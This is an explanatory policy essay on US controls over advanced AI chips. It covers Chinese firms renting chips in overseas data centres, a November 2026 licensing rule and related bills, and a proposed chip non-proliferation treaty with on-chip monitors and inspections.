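A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting them in a data centre abroad. It sends its data over the internet and receives the trained model the same way. This was mostly legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100 equivalents in other countries, roughly twice the capacity of all smuggled chips.

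Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them for such a company, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. BIS named Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher than normal risk of diversion, and Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there.

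The rule controls the equipment and its use. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House has passed, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to license remote access itself. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers overseas data centres and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Chinese companies could try to stay below the rule's threshold by renting small amounts from many providers. Ten rentals of 700 H100s each would give a company 7,000 chips. It could use them to answer customers' questions well enough, but the links between sites are too slow to train one large model efficiently. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers' use, as banks do to detect fraud.

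Restricting one source of computing also affects demand for the others. If Chinese companies lose access to a million rented H100e and cannot replace them with home-made or licensed chips, some will offer smugglers more money. For Washington, a rented chip has an advantage over a smuggled one because the provider knows how much computing the customer uses and can cut it off. A rule that moved a tenth of the rented capacity into the black market would add about 100,000 H100e to the stock of smuggled chips, but would still greatly reduce what Chinese companies could use. It will take months to see whether the new rule has such an effect. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* warns that policymakers who ignore how networks adapt end up reacting to each new technique.

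### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

American controls bind other countries only through American companies and products. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar bargain for AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of powerful AI. The agreement would start with a register of chips, then add random audits and later security features in the hardware.

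Chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods in one respect. Belfield counted 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies at many stages of AI chip production. A few governments could therefore control supply, at least while production remains concentrated. The proposal also assumes that the most advanced AI systems will keep needing huge numbers of chips in one place. Belfield accepts that more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for it.

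Ansari found that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip that record how much computing it does, are also the least developed. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

Rival governments would also have to trust the same hardware. In *Part III* of a study of chips with built-in monitors, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one sabotaged chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. Aarne and Petrie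 acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

The nuclear treaty had similar trouble with hidden activity. Libya was a member throughout its dealings with Khan, and inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s because they concentrated on the sites it had declared. Nuclear inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses, but AI chips are harder to judge because the same chip can run a hospital's software or help to design a weapon.

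A chip treaty would need to offer something to China, the main target of the present controls. Access to chips is the obvious incentive, but it becomes less attractive as China's own chips improve. China has already held up American chips that the United States was willing to sell. A treaty without China could still organise the countries that chips pass through, such as Malaysia and Singapore. It would then be closer to a suppliers' group with inspections than to the nuclear treaty.
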